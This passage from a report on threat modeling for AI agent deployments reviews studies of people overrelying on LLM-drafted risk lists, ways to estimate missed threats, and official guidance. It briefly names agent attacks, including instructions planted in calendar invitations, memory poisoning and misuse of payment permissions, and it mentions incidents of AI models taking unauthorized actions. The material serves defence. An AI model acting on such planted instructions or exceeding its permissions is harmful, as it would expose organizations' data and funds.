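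Staff who trust the AI's draft too much might accept a false suggestion, such as an attack on a web form the company doesn't have, which lowers precision. They might also stop looking for threats once they have read the draft, which leaves recall no better than the draft's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect output or handing over decisions that people should make themselves. This definition covers both errors, although researchers more often describe overreliance as a wrong action than as a failure to act. Overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, so someone who distrusts LLMs may still overrely on them by accepting a bad suggestion when short of time.

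### Privy, with and without an LLM

The tool Privy guides people without privacy expertise through a privacy impact assessment, a report on how a product could harm people's privacy and what its makers will do about it. This is much like a threat model, except that many of the harms involve no attacker. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the tool in *PRIVY* with 24 people who design or develop AI products for consumers. None were privacy experts, but 19 said they had at least some knowledge of privacy, which is probably more than most office managers have.

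Each participant assessed one of two hypothetical products. One was a meeting assistant that uses people's cameras and microphones and sends out a summary afterward. The other was a social media feature that lets users describe who should see a post, such as friends in music groups but not relatives.

Both versions of Privy use the same workflow. Participants described the product, imagined how people might use or misuse it, and summarized what the AI could do and what data it needed. They then had to choose the three risks they considered most important from a list of 12 types, such as surveillance and disclosure. For each risk, they explained how it could arise and who would suffer, then planned fixes. They had 25 minutes for the risks and 15 for the fixes.

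The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to use a template with definitions of the risk types and fixed questions. The other half had help from GPT-4.1, which suggested uses and misuses and wrote an example of each of the 12 risk types for the product. For the fixes, the LLM gave participants questions instead of answers, such as how users could delete the data a product had collected about them.

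Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. At least two experts rated each report, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average with the LLM | Average with the template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
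| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant and large enough to matter. A score of 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree", so the experts tended to doubt the plans made with the template and mildly approve of those made with the LLM.

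The ratings also varied less with the LLM. The standard deviation of the ratings for how specific the plans were was 0.82 with the LLM and 1.70 with the template. Some of that variation comes from experts disagreeing with each other, but the LLM seems to have prevented many of the vaguest plans. That would be valuable to a company that needs acceptable work from many people.

The participants' own contribution is less clear. They could put the LLM's text straight into their reports, and some did. Lee and colleagues did not have the experts rate GPT-4.1's suggestions alone, so the participants may have improved them, made them worse or barely changed them. No group worked without the workflow and the list of risk types, so the experiment also can't show how much those helped.

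Some of the rating questions may also have favored the LLM. The experts judged how much harm a risk could do if it happened, but not how likely it was, so an exaggerated risk could score well. They also judged whether each description matched its risk type, which gave the LLM's users an advantage because the LLM had written an example for every type.

### Three risks per report

A report with three risks can cover at most a quarter of Privy's 12 types. If a product had six serious risks, a report that described three of them well could still get top ratings. The experiment therefore measured the quality of the risks people chose, not how many important ones they missed.

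One question came closer to measuring completeness. It asked the experts to rate whether they could see themselves giving a similar assessment, and an expert who would have chosen other risks might have disagreed. The LLM version also did significantly better on this question. But the experts answered after reading the report, which may have affected what they thought they would have written.

For each product, the 12 participants together raised at least eight types of risk, so they didn't all choose the same three. Lee and colleagues published every participant's risks in their supplementary material but didn't calculate how much any two participants' choices overlapped.

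### What users thought of their reports

Participants rated the two versions about equally useful, and usability scores were nearly identical, at 76.0 out of 100 with the LLM and 75.6 with the template. Each participant tried only one version, so none could compare the two. Still, a company that asked its staff whether they liked their tool would not have learned that one version led to much better reports. Students in the experiment by Mbaka and colleagues also valued a diagram that hadn't made them more accurate.

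Privy's users rated their fixes more favorably than the experts did. They considered their plans effective against 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts' average rating for effectiveness was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". The experts rated the risks themselves higher, averaging 4.58 for relevance and 4.97 for severity. Non-specialists may therefore need more help deciding what to do about a risk than describing it. Several participants asked for examples of how similar products had solved the same problem.

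In interviews, one participant said they wouldn't have thought of risks like surveillance, but recognized them easily on the screen. Another read the suggested uses of the social media feature and thought of a problem the LLM hadn't listed: a user might exclude one group from a post and forget that other people could pass it on. Participants also rejected some suggestions. One dismissed "obtain consent" as too obvious to count as a fix.

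But several participants worried about relying on the LLM too much. One feared that less experienced colleagues would think "sure, this looks good" and accept a suggestion. Another deliberately came up with ideas before reading the LLM's questions, to avoid bias. These participants build AI products for a living and knew that researchers were watching them, so an employee doing an assessment under time pressure may be less careful.

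Neither product was an agent, although the meeting assistant comes close because it listens to people and sends messages. An agent like the 40-person company's would have been a harder test for participants, because an LLM could suggest plausible attacks that the company's permissions already rule out.

### LLM advice on which threats are real

The pilot by Mbaka and Tuma, in which 41 students sorted real threats from bogus ones, also tested LLM advice. All four randomly assigned groups had a written description of each system. One group also had a data flow diagram, one had advice from ChatGPT-3.5, one had both, and one had neither.

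| Extra help | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| LLM | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| LLM and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the LLM recognized more of the real threats but also accepted more of the bogus ones. They called about 15 of the 20 threats real, compared with about 10 for students without it. The LLM therefore seems to have made students more willing to call a threat real, but no better at telling real threats from bogus ones. Students who had both the LLM and the diagram did hardly better than guessing. The groups were small, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

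Saying yes more often may be reasonable when missing a real threat would do more harm than spending an hour on a false one. But it wastes more time when most of the list is false. Suppose an employee at the 40-person company had to go through the 63 combinations from the STRIDE table, a dozen of which are real threats. The employee would keep 11 real threats and 24 false ones at the rates for students with only the LLM, and nine real threats and 16 false ones at the rates for students with no extra help. The false threats in a real table might be easier to spot, because Mbaka and Tuma wrote theirs to sound plausible.

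All 21 students who had the LLM asked it about each threat in their own words and accepted its first advice. Ten of them were new to security, and only two had hands-on experience. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that the LLM's false statements may explain the extra bogus threats. A current model would probably make fewer false statements than ChatGPT-3.5, but students who accept its first answer would still have no protection against the rest.

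They planned to repeat the experiment with professionals. Mbaka presented findings from the full study in 2025 under the title "Less is more". Results were no better with extra material than without it, and adding more didn't improve them. Participants also seem to have found the diagram and the LLM equally useful. Mbaka's slides don't include the number of participants or the size of any difference, so it isn't clear whether the LLM made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. Mbaka's doctoral thesis may include these figures. The slides also list the use of students as a limitation of most of the research.

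These findings don't necessarily conflict with those from Privy. GPT-4.1 is a much better model than ChatGPT-3.5, and the tasks were different. An LLM can help someone write a clear, specific description of a risk without helping them judge whether a threat is real. A threat model requires both clear descriptions and sound judgment, and a well-written description may make a false threat harder to reject.

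### Keeping a draft's mistakes

An experiment on a related task, domain modeling, shows more directly what novices do with an LLM's draft. A domain model shows the main things a piece of software deals with, called classes, and how they relate. A booking platform's classes might include customers, bookings and payments. *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) reports on 127 undergraduates who built domain models from short statements of what users wanted. One group started with an LLM's draft designed for high precision, another with one designed for high recall, and a third without a draft.

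Students who had a draft identified the relationships between classes more accurately, and in simple projects they also found a more complete set of classes. But they tended to keep most of what the draft contained, on average 85% of its correct classes and 67% of its incorrect ones.

These two rates make it possible to estimate how much a novice's review improves a draft. If a share *p* of the draft is correct, then:

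precision after review = 0.85*p* / (0.85*p* + 0.67(1 − *p*))

A novice's review would raise a draft from 60% correct to 66%, or from 90% to 92%. By this estimate, a better draft improves precision far more than the review does. The calculation leaves out anything the students added themselves, and the rates would probably differ for another task or a better draft.

The rates are similar to those in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, where the two groups with LLM advice accepted about 88% of the real threats and 61% of the bogus ones. The similarity could be a coincidence, since judging threats is quite different from choosing classes, but it suggests that Mbaka and Tuma's students weren't unusually trusting.

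Domain models also resemble the diagrams that threat modeling starts from. Suppose an LLM draws the diagram for the 40-person company's agent and leaves out the agent's memory. Staff who keep most of what the LLM gives them might not notice, and their list would omit every threat involving false facts in memory. An invented data store would do less harm, because it would only lead them to list threats that don't apply.

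### Safeguards against each error

Designers of AI tools that suggest threats can try to make people examine the suggestions more critically or think of threats the tool didn't suggest. The evidence for most of these safeguards is thin.

| Safeguard | Error it should reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate each suggestion before accepting it | Accepting false suggestions | Part of Privy's LLM version, with no separate test |
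| The tool shows how certain it is | Accepting false suggestions | Affected reliance on AI in other tasks |
| The draft contains only the likeliest items | Accepting false suggestions | Tested with domain models, not threats |
| The draft contains as many items as possible | Missing what the draft would otherwise omit | Tested with domain models, not threats |
| The tool asks questions instead of giving answers | Both | Part of Privy, with no separate test |
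| Users write their own list first | Failing to look beyond the draft | Suggested by Privy users, with no test |

Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which extra steps and signs of uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI, but they point out that LLMs can't yet produce reliable uncertainty estimates. Labeling a false threat as high-confidence could make overreliance worse.

A short draft that lists only the most likely threats gives people fewer false ones to accept, but leaves them more real ones to think of themselves. A longer draft does the opposite. One Privy user found 7 to 12 suggested risks a lot to keep in mind, and another proposed showing fewer at a time. But if people tend not to look beyond a draft, a short one could leave serious gaps in the threat model.

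As with a catalog, the most direct remedy is for people to write their own list first. One of Privy's users proposed that the tool withhold its suggestions until people had put their own ideas into words. Experts seem to want something similar. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues asked three safety and security specialists in a project on self-driving forestry machines what an LLM should do for them. The specialists wanted to use it partly to check whether their own risk assessment had missed anything.

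Those three and nine other specialists then tried a tool based on Llama 2, an older open model, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They typed 65 requests, 23 of which were attempts to get a better answer by rephrasing or adding detail, while the students in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot had settled for the first advice they got. But Gültekin and colleagues didn't test whether using the LLM as a second check made anyone's assessment more complete. The specialists also had years of experience, so their own lists would have been much better than an office manager's.

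Whether staff think about threats before or after seeing an AI draft may matter, because the draft can keep influencing them after they stop using it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomized experiments in which people who wrote with an LLM's help had less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. If the same is true of identifying threats, asking staff to set the draft aside and think again would be too late.

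None of these studies compared the two orders, though such a comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could take a good list of threats to an agent, remove several, and add several false ones. Half of the participants would get this list immediately and the other half only after writing their own. The number of false threats participants kept would measure the first error, and the number of removed threats they failed to supply would measure the second.

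A rough calculation suggests why staff need to contribute threats of their own. Suppose an LLM's draft for the 40-person company contains eight of the twelve threats on the consultant's list, plus four that don't apply. The office manager reviews it, keeps correct and incorrect threats at the rates from the domain-model experiment, and adds nothing. On average, about 6.8 correct threats and 2.7 incorrect ones remain. Precision rises from 67% to 72%, but recall falls from 67% to 57%. Adding the threat about the two Millers would bring the correct total to 7.8, so the manager would need to think of at least one more to exceed the eight in the unedited draft.

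## Spreading the work across many teams and deployments

One office manager can correct an AI's draft threat model for one agent in perhaps an afternoon. A large organization may need the same work for hundreds of agents, each with its own data, permissions and users. Suppose it has 200 deployments and three security specialists, who can each spend 800 hours a year on threat modeling, for a total of 2,400 hours. Toreon's projects took an average of 69 hours of expert time. At that rate, the 200 deployments would take 13,800 hours, or nearly six years, and many of the agents would change before the specialists reached them.

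The people who run the agents will therefore have to do most of the threat modeling, and the specialists will have to choose which parts of it to check.

### How large Dutch organizations divide the work

Verreydt and colleagues interviewed 13 security staff at seven large Dutch organizations, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) reports the same interviews to the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, which sponsored the research, so the two publications describe one study. The interviews ended in February 2023 and dealt mainly with ordinary software and infrastructure.

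A typical session brings together the developers, an architect and the product owner, who sets the developers' priorities. A facilitator from the central security team introduces the method and writes the report afterward. The introduction ranges from two or three slides to a 45-minute talk. When an organization buys software instead of building it, the operations staff who run its systems are the main participants. This is closer to the situation of a company deploying a vendor's agent. One problem here is that some suppliers provide much less security documentation than others.

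Facilitators are the bottleneck, because security teams didn't have the capacity to help every development team and separate training materials weren't enough to make teams independent. The specialists also had a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, which left them less time for new designs that would have been easier to change. Participants agreed that teams should revisit their threat models, but most teams produced one and rarely updated it. That would be a serious weakness for an agent whose permissions change every few months.

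Follow-up was mostly up to each team, except for some severe problems. Teams had many other priorities, and one product owner didn't find the results exciting enough to act on. Fixes that depended on an outside host could take a long series of emails and phone calls. One participant considered having software open a ticket for every threat, but imagined ending up with ten thousand open tickets. Most of the organizations avoided making threat modeling compulsory because they expected people to treat it as a box to tick.

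The sponsor supplied the contacts, and most interviewees advocated threat modeling. Even they found it hard to show that it worked, and one called it "an article of faith". An organization with three specialists and less enthusiasm would probably have at least as much trouble with follow-up.

### The case for quick threat modeling by everyone

In *Fast, Cheap, Good*, Shostack (2022) argues that the security field undervalues quick methods. Many organizations do no threat modeling, so a fast method may only have to be better than nothing. Engineers also have limited patience for security work and are more likely to agree to a small request than a large one.

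The argument depends on what kinds of flaws systems have. Shostack calls a flaw "light" if finding it takes little knowledge of the system or little security expertise. If many flaws are light, ordinary staff can find them in short sessions, leaving specialists more time for the difficult ones. In the 40-person company, the former employee's login is a light flaw, but leaking data through an image in a chat reply is not. Shostack presents the idea that many flaws are light as an intuition and says that flaws might instead be distributed evenly.

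The evidence for quick methods is mostly anecdotal. In a role-playing game called Security Fictions, one person plays an enemy of the system who wants, for example, to locate a user, and an engineer plays an insider who helps. A session takes 15 to 60 minutes. Developers who tried it came up with realistic threats, and a designer with no security specialty found a way to use misleading characters to impersonate someone. Elevation of Privilege, a card game Shostack created, has a suit for each STRIDE category and a hint on each card. It takes about an hour, and Shostack cites companies that report playing it every week. Shostack's third example, Semgrep, scans code for flaws, so it supports the case for quick methods only by analogy.

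None of these examples shows what share of the threats a quick session finds. Shostack considers judging a threat by whether the organization cares enough to fix it, but notes that organizations sometimes have good reasons not to fix a real problem. That measure also misses threats that nobody raised.

Shostack argues that bad security won't drive out good, just as cheap clothes don't stop people from buying designer ones. But shoppers can see what they are buying, while a manager can't tell from a threat model whether it contains a quarter of the threats or nearly all of them. Its writers may not know either. The LINDDUN students, for example, were convinced they had found every important threat.

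False confidence in a threat model does the most harm when it changes a decision. Suppose a team lists six threats, fixes them, and then gets approval to add a payment tool to its agent because the threat model is finished. The organization might have been safer with no threat model and no payment tool. If the team would have added the tool anyway, the six fixes clearly made the organization safer. Quick threat modeling is therefore safest where a finished threat model isn't grounds for giving an agent more permissions.

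Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* similarly accepts that an LLM might do better than untrained people or no threat modeling at all. But LLM output tends to sound confident and be tedious to read, which is a bad combination for reviewers who lack the skill to judge it. Tiny changes in wording can also change the output dramatically, so the post prefers tuned and tested prompts to casual chats with a bot. Three specialists could maintain one set of these prompts for all 200 teams, but anything the prompts failed to bring out could then be missing from every team's threat model.

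### Combining several teams' lists

An organization can also have several teams analyze the same deployment and merge their lists. If each team finds a share *r* of the threats, and each team's chance of finding a threat is independent of what the others find, then *n* teams together find:

share found = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at 36%, the average for the newspaper students, two teams would find 59% of the threats, three 74% and five 89%.

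Real teams would probably gain less, because some threats are hard for everyone to find. The table compares three cases, and in each one a single team finds 36% of threats on average.

| Teams combined | All threats equally hard | Half found 62% of the time, half 10% | 40% found 90% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 52% | 40% |
| 3 | 74% | 61% | 40% |
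| 5 | 89% | 70% | 40% |

For two teams, the share of threats that both miss equals the square of the average chance of missing a threat, plus the variance of that chance across threats. If half of the threats are easy to find and half are hard, both teams miss about 48% (0.64² + 0.26²), compared with 41% if all are equally hard. If no team knows that a calendar invitation can carry instructions, adding more teams with the same knowledge doesn't help.

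The starting figure of 36% may also be too high. If each team found about 26% of the threats, the students' median, five teams would together find 78%, even if all threats were equally hard to find.

Merging lists also accumulates mistakes. Suppose a system has 60 threats and 81% of each team's entries are correct, as in the newspaper study. If no two teams made the same mistake, five merged lists would contain about 54 correct threats and 25 incorrect ones, which lowers precision to 68%. At the students' average of 25 hours per team, producing the five lists would take 125 hours for one deployment, which few of the 200 deployments would justify.

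Teams that analyze different deployments can learn from each other. Suppose 200 teams each analyze a different agent, and each team has a 2% chance of thinking of a threat that applies to all the agents. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. A specialist who reads every team's list of threats could then ask the other teams about it. At half an hour per list, this would take 100 hours, much less than analyzing the deployments again.

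### Estimating what is missing from the overlap

Two lists can also provide a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 20 correct threats, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all the threats. If its 15 threats are half of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

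The two lists contain 25 different threats, so about five have not been found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate of missing threats depends heavily on who decides which threats match. People could disagree, for example, about whether "stolen customer list" and "leaked contact details" are the same threat. With 12 matches instead of 10, the estimate falls to two missing threats. With eight, it rises to between 10 and 11.

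At the self-driving company, for example, the teams found 40 and 32 correct threats, with 14 in common. Together they found 58 of an estimated 91 threats, which would leave about 33 unfound. The STRIDE team's recall would then be 44%, well below the upper limit of 69% calculated earlier. At the truck maker, the same calculation gives a total of 26, with seven unfound. The estimated totals could be too high, because the teams at each company used different methods, which may have led them to different threats and reduced the overlap.

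### How a shared template hides what is missing

Teams that share a template, a training example or an AI tool will list more of the same threats, regardless of how complete their lists are. Suppose a deployment has 30 real threats, and two teams both copy the 12 that appear in their organization's template. Of the other 18, one team finds eight and the other finds three, with one in common.

| | Independent teams | Teams with the same template |
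|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 30 | 30 |
| Found by the first team | 20 | 20 |
| Found by the second team | 15 | 15 |
| Found by both | 10 | 13 |
| Found by at least one | 25 | 22 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 23 |
| Estimated number missing | 5 | 1 |
| Actual number missing | 5 | 8 |

The lists are as long as before, but the template makes them look almost complete even though more than a quarter of the threats are missing.

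Something similar happened with the AI tool ThreMoLIA. Its two configurations covered 54 and 52 of the imitation bank's flaws, with 48 in common, so the overlap formula estimates a total of 58.5. Together they covered 58, so someone who didn't know the true number would conclude that they had missed at most one flaw, when they had actually missed five.

Leaving the template's threats out of the calculation removes this distortion, but may leave few threats to count. In the example, one team found eight threats outside the template and the other found three. One threat was on both lists, which suggests that 14 are missing, but if two had been, the estimate would be three. Having the second analyst work without the template or the first team's list would be more useful.

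Training can have the same effect as a template. One of Verreydt and colleagues' interviewees complained that teams tend to repeat the threats from a worked example, in which case they might as well have a checklist. In the organization with 200 agents, if 190 teams copied the template and only ten thought of threats themselves, the chance that anyone found the threat that a team has a 2% chance of finding on its own would fall from 98% to 18%.

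### Four ways to use three specialists

The table compares four arrangements. Apart from the 69 hours per full analysis, the times are rough assumptions.

| Arrangement | Specialist hours | Errors it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists model all 200 deployments | 13,800 | Most errors that come from lack of security knowledge | Toreon works this way on individual projects, with no measure of completeness |
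| Specialists model the 20 riskiest deployments and spend an hour checking each of the others | 1,560 | Missed threats in the riskiest deployments, obvious mistakes elsewhere | Some Dutch organizations require threat modeling only for certain applications; the interviews did not measure the effect |
| Specialists separately analyze a random 20 of the others, at 20 hours each | 400 | Threats that teams commonly miss | Researchers have compared teams' lists, but using this as a routine check is a proposal |
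| All 180 other teams analyze an invented deployment with planted flaws | 220 | Teams with low recall, blind spots in the template | Researchers have tested AI tools on known flaws; testing staff this way is a proposal |

The last three arrangements together would take 2,180 hours. That leaves 220 hours for follow-up, or about an hour per deployment, which seems too little given the Dutch experience.

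Choosing the riskiest deployments is itself a judgment that non-specialists may get wrong, as the self-driving engineers did with many of their priorities. Factual questions would be safer than asking teams to rate their own risk:

- Can people outside the organization put text where the agent will read it?
- Can the agent read confidential data?
- Can it send anything out or change any records?

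An agent that meets all three conditions, as the 40-person company's does, would go to a specialist. The answers also need updating, because an agent that starts with read-only access to a calendar could have access to the payment system a year later.

The random sample shows how common serious gaps are among the other 180 deployments. Suppose 18 of them have a serious threat that their teams missed. A sample of 20 would include at least one of those 18 deployments 89% of the time. If the specialists notice such a threat only half of the time, the chance of finding any falls to about 65%. Finding no missed threats in the sample is therefore only modest reassurance, and the 160 deployments outside it benefit only if the specialists pass on what they find.

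Planted flaws directly measure recall. Suppose a team finds six of the ten flaws in the invented deployment and lists 12 correct threats to its own agent. If the two tasks are equally hard, its own agent has about 12 / 0.6 = 20 threats, and the team has missed about eight. Textbook flaws would probably be easier to find than real ones, so this estimate may be too low. The specialists also can't plant a flaw they have never thought of. They should put the flaws in a written description, since weakening a working agent would put real data at risk.

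A penetration test, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, provides a check that doesn't depend on the template. The Dutch organizations used these tests frequently, and the tests again turned up problems that teams had left unfixed. One participant suggested also using the results to identify threats missing from the threat model.

The specialists could also set limits that apply to every agent, such as denying full database access to any agent that reads outside mail. These limits protect deployments whose teams never listed the threat. The experts interviewed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority for AI security. They ranked a shared repository of tools and guidance first in cost-effectiveness. Such a repository could help small organizations, but it would also lead more of them to use the same material.

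### What official guidance asks of organizations

In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It joins a set of guidelines that Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes as non-binding. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that the framework recommends threat modeling to make risk assessment more rigorous, and names memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise as common threats. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a May update added case studies on third-party agents and on automation bias,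 people's tendency to trust automated output too much.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to consider how someone could misuse or manipulate an agent and how it might behave unexpectedly (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions, the centre published more detailed interim advice. It advises organizations to decide how much autonomy the agent needs, threat-model its prompts, tools, networks and services before deployment, and use the results to choose further controls (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). The centre also warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, and plans to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

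The most detailed of these documents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It lists its intended readers as large organizations, infrastructure operators and government, so a 40-person company is not the main audience. The agencies recommend threat modeling with current lists of agent risks, such as those from OWASP and MITRE's ATLAS, but they don't specify who should do the work or how complete the result should be.

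The agencies also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications concentrate on LLM weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's newer list for agents, which they include as further reading, may fill part of that gap. But if most organizations follow the same advice, a threat missing from these few lists could be missing from thousands of threat models. As a partial remedy, the agencies suggest sharing information about new threats. They also suggest analyzing how a whole system can fail, rather than each component separately, though this would probably require a specialist.

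Some of their other recommendations don't depend on a complete list of threats. They want outside experts to regularly review systems with high privileges, and people to approve any action that would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. The organization checks the agent's permissions only when installing it, and an attacker later uses those permissions to approve payments through a compromised tool.

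The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that standard, the 40-person company shouldn't connect its agent to the customer database, and the larger organization should have few or no deployments risky enough to need a full specialist analysis.
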